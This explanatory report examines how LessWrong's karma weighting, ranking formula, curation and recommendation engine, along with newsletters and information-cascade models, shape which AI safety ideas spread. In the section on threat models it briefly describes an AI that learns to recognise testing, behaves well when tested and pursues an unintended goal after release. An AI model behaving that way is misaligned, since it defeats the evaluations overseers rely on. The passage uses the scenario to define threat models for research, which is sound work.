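# How forum design, karma and social networks amplify AI safety ideas

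## The channels that carry AI safety ideas, and what it means to amplify one

AI safety studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field grew up outside universities. Its arguments often appear first as posts on a website, where readers vote on them and criticize them long before the arguments reach a journal or conference, if they ever do. A handful of sites therefore have considerable influence over what people in the field read in a given week.

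Nobody can read everything, so each site has some way of making a few items prominent. Votes, editors and accounts with large followings all affect which items people see. An idea may reach the top of the page because it is good, because the news made it timely, or because a few early readers happened to like it and drew everyone else's attention to it. It is hard to tell from outside which of these happened.

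### Four channels

LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning where much of the AI safety field's open debate takes place. In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky and others began writing on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, about how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality. In 2009 he moved to a new community site, LessWrong, and started it off with daily essays. The *LessWrong FAQ*, written by Ruby, a member of the site's current team, explains that the site has so much about AI because Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and his essays drew readers who cared about both reasoning and AI.

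Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI stopped maintaining the forum around 2012, and by 2016 it was "basically dead", in the words of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that now runs it. A new team relaunched it in 2017. In a later appeal to donors, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone reported that almost every measure of activity was four to five times its 2017 level, and counted about 20 million additional unique users and 70 million additional visits to posts. These are Lightcone's own figures, published to raise money. They average three or four visits per user, and since regulars visit far more often, most of the 20 million must have visited only a few times.

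The same team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 for technical research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. It started with 50 to 100 members from AI companies, nonprofits and universities. Anyone can read it, but people still need approval to post directly. Every post also appears on LessWrong, with an omega symbol beside the title, so the Alignment Forum is more a section of LessWrong with restricted posting than a separate channel.

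Newsletter editors choose which ideas to pass on. LessWrong's moderators pick an average of three posts a week and email them to subscribers. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, the list had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically more than half of them open the email. Lightcone counted about 30,000 new posts on the site in the seven years or so after its relaunch, which is roughly 80 a week. At that rate, fewer than one post in twenty is emailed to subscribers and gains the 15,000 or more readers who open the email. Other newsletters depend on one person's taste. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018 to summarise recent work for colleagues who had no time to read all of it.

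Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote a lot for LessWrong in its early years, has published Astral Codex Ten since 2021 as the successor to his blog Slate Star Codex. AI is one of its many subjects, and many of its readers have no professional connection with the field. In *Open Thread 413*, he shared Lightcone's fundraising appeal and mentioned that Lightcone had designed the website for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that he helped write. There is nothing underhand in telling readers about people whose work he values, but someone who meets an idea on LessWrong, then in a newsletter, then on its own website may count three independent endorsements when all of them come from one circle of colleagues.

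X began in 2006 as Twitter, a service for short public messages. Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and renamed it X in 2023. Unlike the other channels, it has no special tie to AI safety, but AI company staff, academics, journalists and officials all use it, and people who have never heard of a forum can come across its arguments there. Software orders each user's feed individually. Advertising pays for much of X, whereas LessWrong relies on donations, which Ruby hopes will weaken the temptation to chase clicks.

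### Attention, belief and effort

A threat model is an account of how an AI system could cause serious harm, specific enough to guide research. In one example, a model acquires a goal during training that its developers did not intend, and learns to recognise when they are testing it. It then behaves well in tests and pursues the unintended goal after release. Each step gives researchers something to look for. They can check, for instance, whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use and whether its behaviour changes when it does. "AI might become dangerous" is too vague to be a threat model, because nobody could design an experiment around it.

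When people say a threat model is "spreading", they may mean that it is gaining attention, belief or effort. Attention is what people look at and discuss, which shows up as views, votes, links and replies. Belief is how likely a person privately thinks the threat model is to be correct. Effort is the research time, money and staff that go into studying or preventing the harm.

Attention is the easiest of these to count, but it is a poor measure of the others. The *LessWrong FAQ* encourages readers to use an upvote to mean "I want to see more of this", and a reader can want to see more of an argument she thinks is wrong. Effort is no better as a measure of belief, and a field can produce many papers on a threat model that most of its researchers doubt. A researcher might give a scenario a 5% chance and still spend years on it because the harm would be enormous. Her colleague might find the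 scenario convincing but work on something else because he can't think of an experiment worth running.

### Amplification and concentration

Amplification is the extra attention an idea gets because of a platform's rules or network, beyond what its merit or outside events would bring. Suppose 5,000 people read a post, but only 2,000 would have read it if nobody had seen a score, a ranking or a famous name attached to it. Amplification accounts for the other 3,000. Amplification is hard to study mostly because researchers have to estimate the 2,000, since the site's logs only record the actual readers.

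LessWrong's traffic illustrates how hard it is to separate a forum's influence from that of outside events. Many of the site's metrics peaked in 2023. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone attributes this largely to the launch of ChatGPT and two pieces by Yudkowsky, his "List of Lethalities" and an article in *TIME*. The launch and the *TIME* article came from outside the forum, though Yudkowsky founded LessWrong. But the "List of Lethalities", a catalogue of reasons to expect AI to end in disaster, was posted on the forum, and some readers found it because others had voted it up. Lightcone's explanation may well be right overall, and it still doesn't establish how much the site's own design contributed to the peak.

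Concentration is the degree to which a small share of posts or authors receives most of the attention. It is easier to measure than amplification because it needs only the logs. It does not prove amplification, though people often take it as proof. If a few posts are much better than the rest, attention would concentrate on them even if readers never saw a vote. Amplification can also spread attention more evenly, as when an editor keeps picking good posts by unknown authors.

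### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) defines an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process in which people voice a perception, which makes it come to mind more easily and so seem more plausible to others, who then voice it too. The idea rests on the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example.

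Two motives drive the process. The first is informational, where people copy others who seem to know. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a neighbourhood near a waste dump, where residents A, B and C are convinced that the dump is spreading cancer. D has no evidence of her own, but she reasons that her friends can't all be wrong and comes to believe it too. The second motive is reputational, where people copy others to be well thought of. In this version of the example, C is privately unconvinced but endorses the alarm so that nobody will call him stupid or callous.

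The two motives reinforce each other. If D arrives after C has spoken, she assumes he believes in the danger and becomes alarmed, although she would have felt safe had she known his doubts. Kuran and Sunstein call C's behaviour knowledge falsification, meaning that he publicly misstates his private beliefs about a risk. They add in a footnote that the motives can also conflict. If a powerful newspaper columnist dismisses the danger, a resident who wants to stay on good terms with the columnist may pretend to be calm while her neighbours grow worried, and so slow the cascade.

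Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, in New York State, where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste and a neighbourhood later grew up beside it. Local newspaper stories and an energetic residents' campaign spread alarm in 1978, and by early 1980 network news was covering the place almost daily. Congress passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years on cleaning up waste sites. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that it had taken some 6,000 samples and found no evidence of contamination in the area. Yet in polls of 1987 and 1988 Americans still ranked waste sites as the country's leading environmental problem, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the clean-up. Attention, belief and effort had risen together but did not fall together, and funding kept growing for more than a decade after the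 studies that, in their view, should have stopped it.

Kuran and Sunstein picked their cases to illustrate damaging mistakes, so the cases can't show how often cascades lead to such mistakes. In a footnote, they admit to exploiting their readers' availability heuristic. They also hold that cascades can do good by forcing attention onto problems that a society has long ignored. The term "cascade" describes how a belief spread, and a belief that spread this way may be true.

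A cascade can form even when everyone acts sensibly, because people with little information of their own have good reason to follow those who appear to have more. Kuran and Sunstein treat this lack of reliable private information as the key precondition for an informational cascade that ends in error. It is debatable whether AI safety meets this condition. Many forum readers have technical training, and people who know a lot tend to resist cascades. But threat models often concern systems that nobody has built yet, so even experts have few observations of their own to weigh against their peers' opinions.

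Kuran and Sunstein, who wrote long before these forums existed, also describe local cascades, which spread within a group whose members talk mainly to one another and discount what outsiders tell them. A specialist forum could easily be such a group. Kuran and Sunstein note that the group's private judgments may in principle be closer to the truth than those of the wider society, so a local cascade is not in itself a reason to side with the outsiders.

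From here on, this report focuses mainly on informational copying. Forums and feeds are designed to show readers what earlier readers thought, and researchers can record and sometimes alter those signals. Reputational copying surely happens in AI safety too, as in any small profession where people hire, fund and befriend each other. But someone who endorses a view for the sake of their reputation leaves the same public record as someone who believes it, and telling them apart usually takes a confidential survey or a long interview.

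### What the evidence has to answer

Four questions about amplification need separate answers. The first is how concentrated attention is, which can be counted once somebody has the data. The second is whether early signals, such as the first few votes or a mention by a well-followed account, cause later attention or merely predict it because early and late readers recognise the same good work. If they do cause it, the third question is whether the extra attention speeds uptake, so that people believe a threat model and work on it sooner than they otherwise would. The fourth is whether it also speeds abandonment, so that they drop it sooner. An early vote might double a post's readership without changing anyone's mind, and Love Canal suggests that people can take far longer to abandon an idea than the two years they took to adopt it.

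Different kinds of evidence suit different questions. Theory can show that a cascade is possible among sensible people and under what conditions it should start or collapse, but not that one has occurred. Experiments give the best evidence of cause, because researchers can give an early vote to randomly chosen posts and compare them with other posts that are, on average, equally good. However, experiments are seldom run on AI safety forums, and they more often measure scores or downloads than changes in someone's research. Platform data cover many real readers and establish how concentrated attention is, but on their own they cannot distinguish a popular post from a good one.

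Surveys and interviews can show what people believe and whom they trust, but respondents choose whether to answer and may not know where their opinions came from. Case histories put events in order over years, which makes them especially useful for studying how people abandon ideas, since few experiments run long enough to observe this. But they can't show what would have happened otherwise, and they mostly cover threat models that caught on, because those are the ones people remember well enough to write about.

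## The voting and ranking rules of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Suppose a researcher publishes a LessWrong post arguing that an AI system could behave well in tests and pursue other goals after release. How many people read it depends partly on the argument and partly on rules that apply to every post. A moderator decides whether the post belongs on the front page, readers vote on it, and a formula weighs their votes against its age. The site's team wrote in *1 9 2018 update frontpage views* (2018) that it wanted a system in which "the most important ideas bubble up into public common knowledge".

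### Front page or personal blog

Moderators review every new post. If it isn't spam, they either leave it on the author's personal blog or, with the author's permission, promote it to the front page. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, a front-page post has to be relevant to the site's main interests, avoid recent events, and try to explain rather than persuade. Divisive topics and discussions of the community generally stay on personal blogs.

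The homepage's main list of posts leaves out personal posts unless the reader ticks a box. Most readers probably never do. In *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]*, a 2025 announcement, a LessWrong developer observed that very few users adjust their settings, even when they would like the result better. Readers who go looking for personal posts can still find them in the site's archive and on the author's profile.

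The front-page rule was looser in January 2018, when anyone could post there and moderators moved a post back only if it broke the site's norms. The team already planned to raise the requirements as the site grew.

A general argument about how training could go wrong fits the current front-page criteria well, but a post about last week's accident at an AI company may not, even if the accident is better evidence for the same threat model. So a low score doesn't always mean that front-page readers saw a post and disliked it.

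Authors with more than 50 karma can delete comments on their own personal posts and ban users from commenting there, and those with more than 2,000 can do the same on their front-page posts. They first have to choose a moderation style, from "Easy Going" to "Reign of Terror". An established author could therefore delete a critic's reply, though the critic could still write a separate post.

### Votes and vote strength

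A reader can upvote or downvote a post, and can hold the button down to make either vote a strong one. The number of points a vote is worth depends on the voter's karma, which is the total karma on everything they have written. The table is based on LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, which the site's editors last updated in April 2024.

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
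| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The weight of a user's strong vote rises quickly over their first 1,000 karma and much more slowly after that. It starts at one point and reaches six at 1,000 karma, nine at 10,000 and 16 at 500,000. Most of the inequality in voting power is therefore between newcomers and regulars, and the most prolific authors have only a modest advantage over other regulars.

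A score of 30 might come from 30 newcomers or from three strong votes by users with 25,000 karma each. Readers who hover over the score can see how many people voted.

A post's score includes its author's own vote, which is a strong upvote by default, according to a commenter on LessWrong's vote-strength page. The same post would therefore start at one point if a newcomer wrote it and at nine if the author had 10,000 karma.

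Comments have a second vote for agreement, which the team still described as an experiment in July 2022. A reader can upvote a comment for being well argued and also mark that she disagrees with it. This is the closest the site comes to recording belief separately from attention, but the *LessWrong FAQ* describes the agreement vote only for comments. A post that proposes a new threat model gets a karma score but no count of how many readers found it convincing.

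### How long a post stays visible

LessWrong borrowed its ranking formula from Hacker News, a site where programmers share and vote on links. In its simplest form the formula is:

score = karma / (age + c)^g

Age is the number of hours since publication. The constant c prevents division by zero when a post is new, and g, known as gravity, sets how fast the score falls.

*How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives that site's version as (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age + 2)^1.8, multiplied by any penalties. Raising every score to the power 1.25 keeps the posts in the same order and turns the formula, without penalties, into (votes − 1) / (age + 2)^2.25, so c is 2 and g is 2.25 in the simple form. The numbers below use these values and ignore the subtracted vote. They are illustrative, because LessWrong's developers may use other constants and can change them at any time.

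Let s be the lowest score that still earns a place on the list. A post is visible at age t as long as:

karma / (t + c)^g ≥ s

Multiplying both sides by (t + c)^g, dividing by s and taking the g-th root gives the age at which the post drops off:

t = (karma / s)^(1/g) − c

Because 1/g is less than one, each extra point of karma adds less time than the one before. If s is 0.02, a post with 30 points stays up for about 24 hours and a post with 60 points for about 33.

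A post can realistically stay on the front page for about a day. In 2024 one user counted 15 posts in the front page's list, and the site gets about 80 new posts a week, or 11 to 12 a day. If all of them competed for those 15 places, the average post would stay on the list for about 31 hours. Personal posts don't compete, so the average for front-page posts should be longer, but a weak post can disappear much sooner.

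Suppose two equally good posts, A and B, appear at the same moment. Each starts with five points and gains one point an hour from readers while it is on the list. Soon after publication, a user with 25,000 karma happens to open A and gives it a strong upvote, worth ten points. B drops off the list after 23 hours with 28 points, while A stays for a little over 28 hours and finishes with 43. Ten of A's 15 extra points come from the strong vote, and the other five come from the extra hours on the list.

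This assumes that a higher place on the list doesn't attract votes faster. If A's better position brings in 1.5 points an hour, A lasts 35 hours and finishes with about 68 points, 40 more than B. In that case, one person's vote has more than doubled A's final score. Whether early votes really affect readers this way is an empirical question.

An early strong downvote can do more damage. If the same user had strongly downvoted A, its karma would have fallen from five to minus five, below any positive cut-off. A would have dropped off the list immediately, and readers who might have voted it back up would have had to find it another way.

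These results depend on g. A lower g makes karma matter more relative to age, so an early vote keeps a post's score up for longer. Doubling a post's karma multiplies the t + c at which it falls to a given score by about 1.4 when g is 2.25, and by about 1.8 when g is 1.2.

LessWrong also adjusts karma by topic before applying the formula. According to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, the default settings boost posts about rationality and "world modeling" (how the world works). The team introduced the boosts when AI posts seemed likely to take over the site. Without a boost, an AI post needs more votes than an equally new post about reasoning to rank as high. These defaults restrain AI safety ideas, although each user can change or remove the weights.

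In 2013 Hacker News severely penalised "controversial" stories in its ranking once they reached 40 comments, while LessWrong's moderators deal with heated arguments by hand, for instance by locking a thread or hiding it from the homepage's list of recent discussions.

Timing also affects the comments below a post, which are sorted by score by default, highest first. In a comment on the *LessWrong FAQ*, one user complained that good early comments stay at the top and keep collecting votes, while good late ones go unnoticed. He suggested ranking comments by upvotes per view since they were posted, and a member of the team promised to raise this with colleagues. A thorough rebuttal of a threat model may take several days to write. By then the post has probably left the front page, and the first reactions are at the top of the comments.

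### Curation and the annual review

Moderators can also make a post prominent independently of the formula. They curate posts from the front page that they find especially well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important, and email them to subscribers. The *LessWrong FAQ* describes a homepage section for the three newest curated posts. At three curated posts a week, each stays there for about seven days, several times longer than the average post stays on the main list.

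The published criteria for curation don't mention karma, but moderators are more likely to notice a post that stays visible for longer.

Once a year LessWrong asks users to vote on which older posts have proved valuable. In January 2022 the moderator Raemon asked whether users wanted quadratic voting in the "Final Voting Phase", according to the list of posts in LessWrong's *Site Meta*. Under quadratic voting each person has a fixed budget of points, and the points used on an item equal the square of the votes it receives from that person, so one vote uses one point, two use four and three use nine. A voter can back a favourite heavily but has less left for everything else. Strong votes on new posts, which users cast by holding down a button, don't draw on a budget.

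### Recommendations and the personalised feed

Until 2024, logged-in users who had not changed their topic weights saw much the same list. In June 2024 the team switched the default for logged-in users to a mixture called Enriched. Half the posts come from the old formula, now called Latest. An outside company's recommendation engine picks the other half for each reader, based on which posts that reader has clicked on, read as far as the comments, or voted on.

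The team argued in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* that the old formula showed people almost only recent posts. They thought it very unlikely that the posts most worth a newcomer's time all dated from the last week or two. They also argued that the formula encouraged everyone to discuss the latest posts, even though the site was meant to be timeless.

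After a trial in which the engine got more clicks by favouring clickbait, the developers set quotas by post age. Half of its recommendations had to be more than a year old, 30% between 30 days and a year old, and 20% less than 30 days old. Since the engine filled half of the default list for logged-in readers, about a quarter of the posts on that list were more than a year old.

As a result, fewer places are open to new posts. If the list still has 15 places, the formula fills only seven or eight, and the average stay falls from roughly 31 hours to roughly 16. The cut-off also rises, so a few early points may matter more to whether a post stays on the list.

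Old posts can resurface without any new votes. Someone who joins in 2025 may come across a threat model from 2019 because people with similar reading habits liked it. This helps readers find good older work, but it can also bring back arguments that researchers have since answered. One user pointed out that comments on the site's oldest posts appear in date order, so later corrections end up at the bottom. A developer replied that those posts had no threading, so the conversations would make no sense in any other order.

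The team knew it was giving up two benefits of the old formula, which let voters predict almost exactly how their votes would change what others saw and let everyone know roughly what everyone else had seen. Half of the new list still uses the old formula, and readers can switch back to Latest entirely.

In May 2025 the team began testing a personalised feed of posts, comments and short remarks called quick takes. Following a person makes their writing more likely to appear in it. The feed's developer promised to explain how it chose items and to let users set how heavily it drew on each source. The suggested posts are an exception to this openness, because they come from the same recommendation engine, whose workings the team can't see.

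The developer described his doubts about the project in *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]*. He worried that feeds elsewhere had trained people to prefer short, quickly rewarding items, while some good arguments need a long and effortful set-up. He also admitted that donors like to see activity rising, so a site without advertising may still have some reason to chase clicks.

Some users disliked the feed. One wanted to see recent comments in chronological order and distrusted any randomness because it felt like a way to make the site addictive. Another preferred the old list of comments because he could be confident he wasn't missing anything and got more answers when he replied to fresh comments.

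The team has since taken the feed out of beta and released it to everyone, replacing Recent Discussion, which listed new comments purely by time. The front page now combines a list of posts with a feed that each reader can adjust. For logged-in readers, half of the posts in the list are personal recommendations by default. Two people who visit LessWrong at the same time therefore no longer see the same front page, and you can't tell from a post's score alone which of them saw it.

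### The Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum shares its code and database with LessWrong, but a small group controls what appears on it. Its 50 to 100 members can post without review and, according to the forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, can also promote other people's LessWrong posts and comments to the forum. By then several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, so many of the contributors can't have been full members.

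Alignment Forum posts automatically appear on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post reaches the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it. Non-members can also submit posts to the Alignment Forum. These appear on LessWrong immediately, and administrators accept or reject them for the Alignment Forum within three days, giving at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection.

In the meantime, the administrators watch how LessWrong users react to the post. If several members are already discussing it there, the administrators will probably promote it. Luck on LessWrong can therefore affect which posts reach the Alignment Forum. In the example above, post A's extra hours on the front page give members more time to notice it. If one of them promotes it, A gains the omega symbol and a new group of expert readers, while B, which is just as good, may get neither.

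The two sites keep separate karma. The Alignment Forum shows only its own score, while LessWrong shows both. But according to the *LessWrong FAQ*, when a member votes on a shared post, the vote changes both scores. Because the scores have some votes in common, a post that does well on both sites has not necessarily won over two separate audiences.

A survey of 34 early users, taken during the forum's open beta, gives some idea of the group's tastes. They rated how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale where four meant once every week or two and five meant a third of everything they saw. Theoretical research of the kind typical of MIRI averaged 4.4, and machine-learning research of the kind done by safety teams at AI companies averaged 4.2. Forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive, excluding those unusually relevant to alignment, averaged only 2.2. The sample was small,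 and today's members may want something different. At the time, a threat model presented as a technical argument probably had a better chance of promotion than one that rested on a forecast.

Membership in the AI Alignment Forum is hard to get, and the criteria are vague. In the forum's guide, an imagined professional in the field asks whether she shouldn't be a member, and the answer is "Maybe but not definitely!" Even people who do excellent work full time may not qualify, and an invitation is likely only once several existing members are excited about their work. There is no qualifying score or list of requirements, so someone without an invitation can't easily tell what is missing.

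The moderators say they set a high bar for membership of the Alignment Forum because every member can promote posts, which takes a lot of trust. They want researchers to be able to rely on everything there being interesting, and they accept that the forum will miss some good work as a result. They add that non-members can take part through LessWrong. These reasons are sensible, but they don't make the criteria any clearer. An independent board oversees major decisions, though it consists largely of representatives of the field's main organisations, who may well share the members' tastes.

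The forum's official reading list also influenced what at least one newcomer read first. He wrote beneath the guide that the list was the first clear advice he had found when he became interested in alignment in late 2021. He began with *Embedded Agency*, a series on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, because it was at the top. He found it a confusing introduction and didn't realise at first that there was much else to read. Another commenter noted that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and the team agreed that the list needed updating.

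### The dispute over weighted votes

Weighted voting was LessWrong's own choice. *Describing HN submissions; estimating manipulability*, an account of a voting experiment on Hacker News, found no sign that the site gave more weight to upvotes from users with more karma. The EA Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, did adopt LessWrong's system, and its users have argued about it for years.

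Critics think the weights entrench the views of insiders. *Revisiting the karma system* raises the worry that a fairly small number of people influence which threads and comments everyone else sees, and that this makes groupthink worse. Its writer had fewer than a dozen top-level posts but already had a strong vote worth five points and was close to six. Supporters had argued that the flattening scale would keep such gaps small. The post argues that three to six times a beginner's voting power is already far too much, especially on comments, which get so few votes that one or two strong ones stand out.

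A user in *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* was shocked to find that insiders could have up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders. Reaching that maximum takes 500,000 karma, and the regulars who gave their own figures in that discussion had strong votes worth eight. One participant in *Vote power should scale with karma* thought even eight was too many and suggested four or five. He had seen reasonable comments in debates about animal welfare sink after a couple of heavy downvotes.

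The rules make entrenchment possible. Users gain voting power from karma, and karma comes disproportionately from people who already have voting power. Someone who finds the regulars' favourite threat models convincing will tend to earn karma faster than someone who doesn't, and will then have more say over what succeeds. LessWrong also automatically restricts how much heavily downvoted users can post. A good sceptic may still do well, since readers can and do upvote arguments they reject. The critics offer examples but haven't measured how often readers do this.

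Defenders see karma as a rough measure of judgement. Toby Tremlett (2025), in *Poll*, called it an imperfect but very helpful guide to how useful a writer has been to the EA Forum, and thought that people with a lot of it generally had good taste in posts. He also thought weighted votes made moderation sustainable. He usually agreed with the negative scores he saw on posts, and when strong downvotes lowered the score of something he thought was good, he strongly upvoted it.

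Another defence of weighted votes is that they protect the site during sudden growth. A commenter on LessWrong's vote-strength page recalled that the weights were partly meant to stop waves of new users from swamping the site and its culture. Without weighting, people who discovered AI risk during the 2023 surge of interest could have outvoted those who had spent years on the subject, and pushed up posts that repeated familiar points. With weighting, 100 regulars with 1,000 karma each can match 600 complete newcomers if the regulars all use strong votes.

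Whether that is protection or entrenchment depends on whether the regulars are right. Tremlett's agreement with the downvotes is weak evidence that they are, because an experienced user is likely to share other experienced users' taste, good or bad. A better test would be to recount old votes at one point each and compare how well the weighted and unweighted scores predicted which posts people still valued years later. Neither Tremlett nor the critics report such a test.

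The effect of weighting also depends on how often people use their strong votes. One LessWrong user reviewed six weeks of their own votes and reported strong-upvoting somewhere between 5% and 25% of posts but hardly any comments. They often cast strong votes during community controversies. If other regulars vote similarly, the weights matter most when members are divided, which is when the critics most want newcomers to have a voice.

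Another complaint is that karma inflates over time. As users accumulate karma, their votes count for more, so the same number of readers produces a higher score than it did a few years earlier. A commenter in *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* suspected that the EA Forum's scores rose sharply around December 2018 because the site had just introduced weighted and strong votes. As far as the commenter knew, nobody had re-weighted the old votes, so an old comment might have 13 points from 13 voters. At one point, according to *Sort forum posts by*, 32 of the forum's 50 highest-scoring posts were less than a year old. The forum had also been growing quickly, which would have raised the scores of newer posts even if every vote counted equally.

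Karma inflation makes little difference to the daily ranking, because a post competes with others of about the same age. If every score doubles, the cut-off s also doubles, so karma / s is unchanged and each post stays on the list for the same time. Inflation matters much more when posts from different years compete. A newcomer who sorts LessWrong's archive by top score may see too many recent posts near the top and conclude that readers never thought much of the older threat models.

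## Models of how an idea is taken up

An early strong vote can keep a post on LessWrong's front page for several more hours, but this matters only if the people who see the post respond to it. Some readers may treat a high score as evidence that the argument is sound. Others may infer nothing from the score and vote on whatever the site shows them. A cautious researcher might ignore the site and wait to take the idea seriously until enough colleagues do. Economists and sociologists have a model for each of these responses, and the models differ in how much luck is involved and whose opinion matters most.

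### The information cascade

An information cascade occurs when a series of people copy earlier choices because those choices outweigh their own evidence. For example, Kuran and Sunstein's resident D came to fear the waste dump because her friends did. Two papers worked out the mathematics independently. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) showed that people who are trying to choose well can end up copying others instead of using what they know. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) reached the same conclusion with a simpler set-up, which is easy to apply to a new threat model.

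Suppose researchers decide, one at a time, whether to work on a threat model. It is either worth working on or it isn't, and both are equally likely at the outset. Each researcher has a private opinion that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others' opinions. She can see what everyone before her chose but not why. If her evidence is evenly balanced, she tosses a coin.

Amir decides first and follows his own opinion. If he takes up the idea, Beth, who decides second, can tell that his opinion was favourable. If hers is favourable too, she also takes it up. If hers is unfavourable, the two opinions cancel out and she decides by tossing a coin.

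Carla sees that Amir and Beth have both taken the idea up. If it is worth working on, the chance of this happening was:

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595

The second factor is the chance that Beth had a favourable opinion, plus the chance that she had an unfavourable one and the coin sent her Amir's way. If the idea is not worth working on, the chance was:

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195

The odds in favour of the idea are therefore about three to one, a probability of 75%. If Carla's own opinion is unfavourable, she multiplies the first number by 0.3 and the second by 0.7, which gives 0.179 against 0.137. The idea still has a 57% chance of being worth her time, so she should take it up despite her own opinion.

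Carla would have taken up the idea whatever her own opinion was, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. The hundredth researcher sees 99 people working on the idea, but 97 of them followed the first two, one of whom may have decided by a coin toss.

If Amir and Beth make opposite choices, the choices cancel out and Carla is in the same position Amir was. Each new pair has a 21% chance of doing this, so a cascade almost always starts early.

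| | After two people | After four people | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right cascade | 59.5% | 72.0% | 75.3% |
| No cascade yet | 21.0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Wrong cascade | 19.5% | 23.6% | 24.7% |

If p is the chance that one person's opinion is right, the chance that the crowd ends in the right cascade is:

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

When p is 0.7, one person working alone is wrong 30% of the time. A crowd of hundreds of people watching each other does hardly better, and is wrong about 25% of the time. If just 11 of them had written down their opinions before seeing anyone else's, the majority would have been wrong only about 8% of the time.

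The order of opinions can decide whether people take up an idea. If the first two opinions are favourable and the next two are not, everybody takes it up, but if the same four come in reverse order, everybody rejects it.

Putting an expert first can make a group less accurate. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of research since 1992, consider a case where the first person to decide is slightly better informed than everyone else. If Amir is right 71% of the time and Beth knows it, she follows him even when she disagrees, and so does everyone else. The group is then right 71% of the time instead of 75%. The review mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the juniors from deferring to their elders. LessWrong can't control the order in which its readers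 vote, and a well-known author's name is on a post before anyone votes.

People in this model know that anyone who joins after Beth adds no new evidence, so the odds stay at three to one however many join. This also makes the cascade easy to upset. Real people often count the same evidence twice. A newcomer who saw ten researchers working on the idea and assumed that each had decided independently would put the odds at (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to one. The review describes models in which people who make this mistake become steadily more certain of the wrong answer.

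Banerjee's version has many options instead of two. Only one is right, the others earn nothing, however close they are, and some people have no information at all. A random pick is almost certain to be wrong, so it makes sense to copy somebody else's choice, which has some chance of being right. A newcomer choosing among dozens of possible research topics is in much the same position.

### How well a forum fits the model

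Forum readers see arguments as well as votes, which is the biggest difference from the model. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledged in 1992 that people who could communicate credibly and at no cost would converge on the right answer. *Social Learning with Questions* (2018) shows that even one yes-or-no question to the person immediately ahead can be enough to prevent permanent mistakes, provided that everyone knows which questions the others will ask. A comment thread lets readers ask far more, and an objection can persuade people who would otherwise follow the score.

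But a technical post may take an hour to check, while its score takes a second to read. In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that lasting mistakes become possible again if finding out why others made their choices takes even a little effort, because asking isn't worth the trouble once the crowd's choice seems reliable enough. The effect is stronger if forming their own opinions also takes people effort. Beth can't improve on copying Amir by forming her own opinion, because at best it would leave her undecided. So she copies him, as does everyone after her, and all their choices depend on Amir's work alone.

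People also pass on only some of the reasons they have heard. The review describes a case in which each person learns the private evidence of the person just before them, yet the group can still settle permanently on the wrong choice. Comment threads have an advantage over conversation because they keep old reasons available, as long as people go back and read them.

A vote conveys less than a comment. Cascades depend on people having few options, because a yes or no hides how close the decision was. If people could state any probability from 0 to 100%, each answer would usually reveal a little of what that person knew, and later readers could keep learning from the answers. A few extra options don't always help, though. Suppose people can say only "no", "unsure" or "yes", which count as 0, 0.5 and 1, and the penalty is the square of the error. Someone whose favourable opinion is right 70%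 of the time expects to lose 0.3 by saying "yes" and 0.25 by saying "unsure". She would therefore say "unsure" whether her opinion was favourable or unfavourable, and so would everyone after her. The typical error is then 0.5, but according to the review, five evenly spaced options bring it below 0.2.

Forum readers don't act in strict sequence either. Several may read a post before it has a meaningful score, so their votes are independent evidence of the kind that a cascade destroys. Others can choose to wait. The review covers models in which people decide when to act, and those with the best information go first because they have the least to gain from watching others. In one model, nobody acts until the best-informed person does, and then everyone follows at once. On a forum, this would look like a long silence followed by a burst of agreement, all based on one person's judgement.

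Most readers who dislike a post leave without lowering its score. If people saw only how many others had adopted an idea, and not how many had considered it, a cascade of rejection could not begin, because a low number might just mean that they were early. Once they know roughly how late they are, a low number counts against the idea. LessWrong shows a post's age beside its score, so a two-day-old post with six points looks like something that many people saw and didn't care for, even if it spent most of those two days off the front page.

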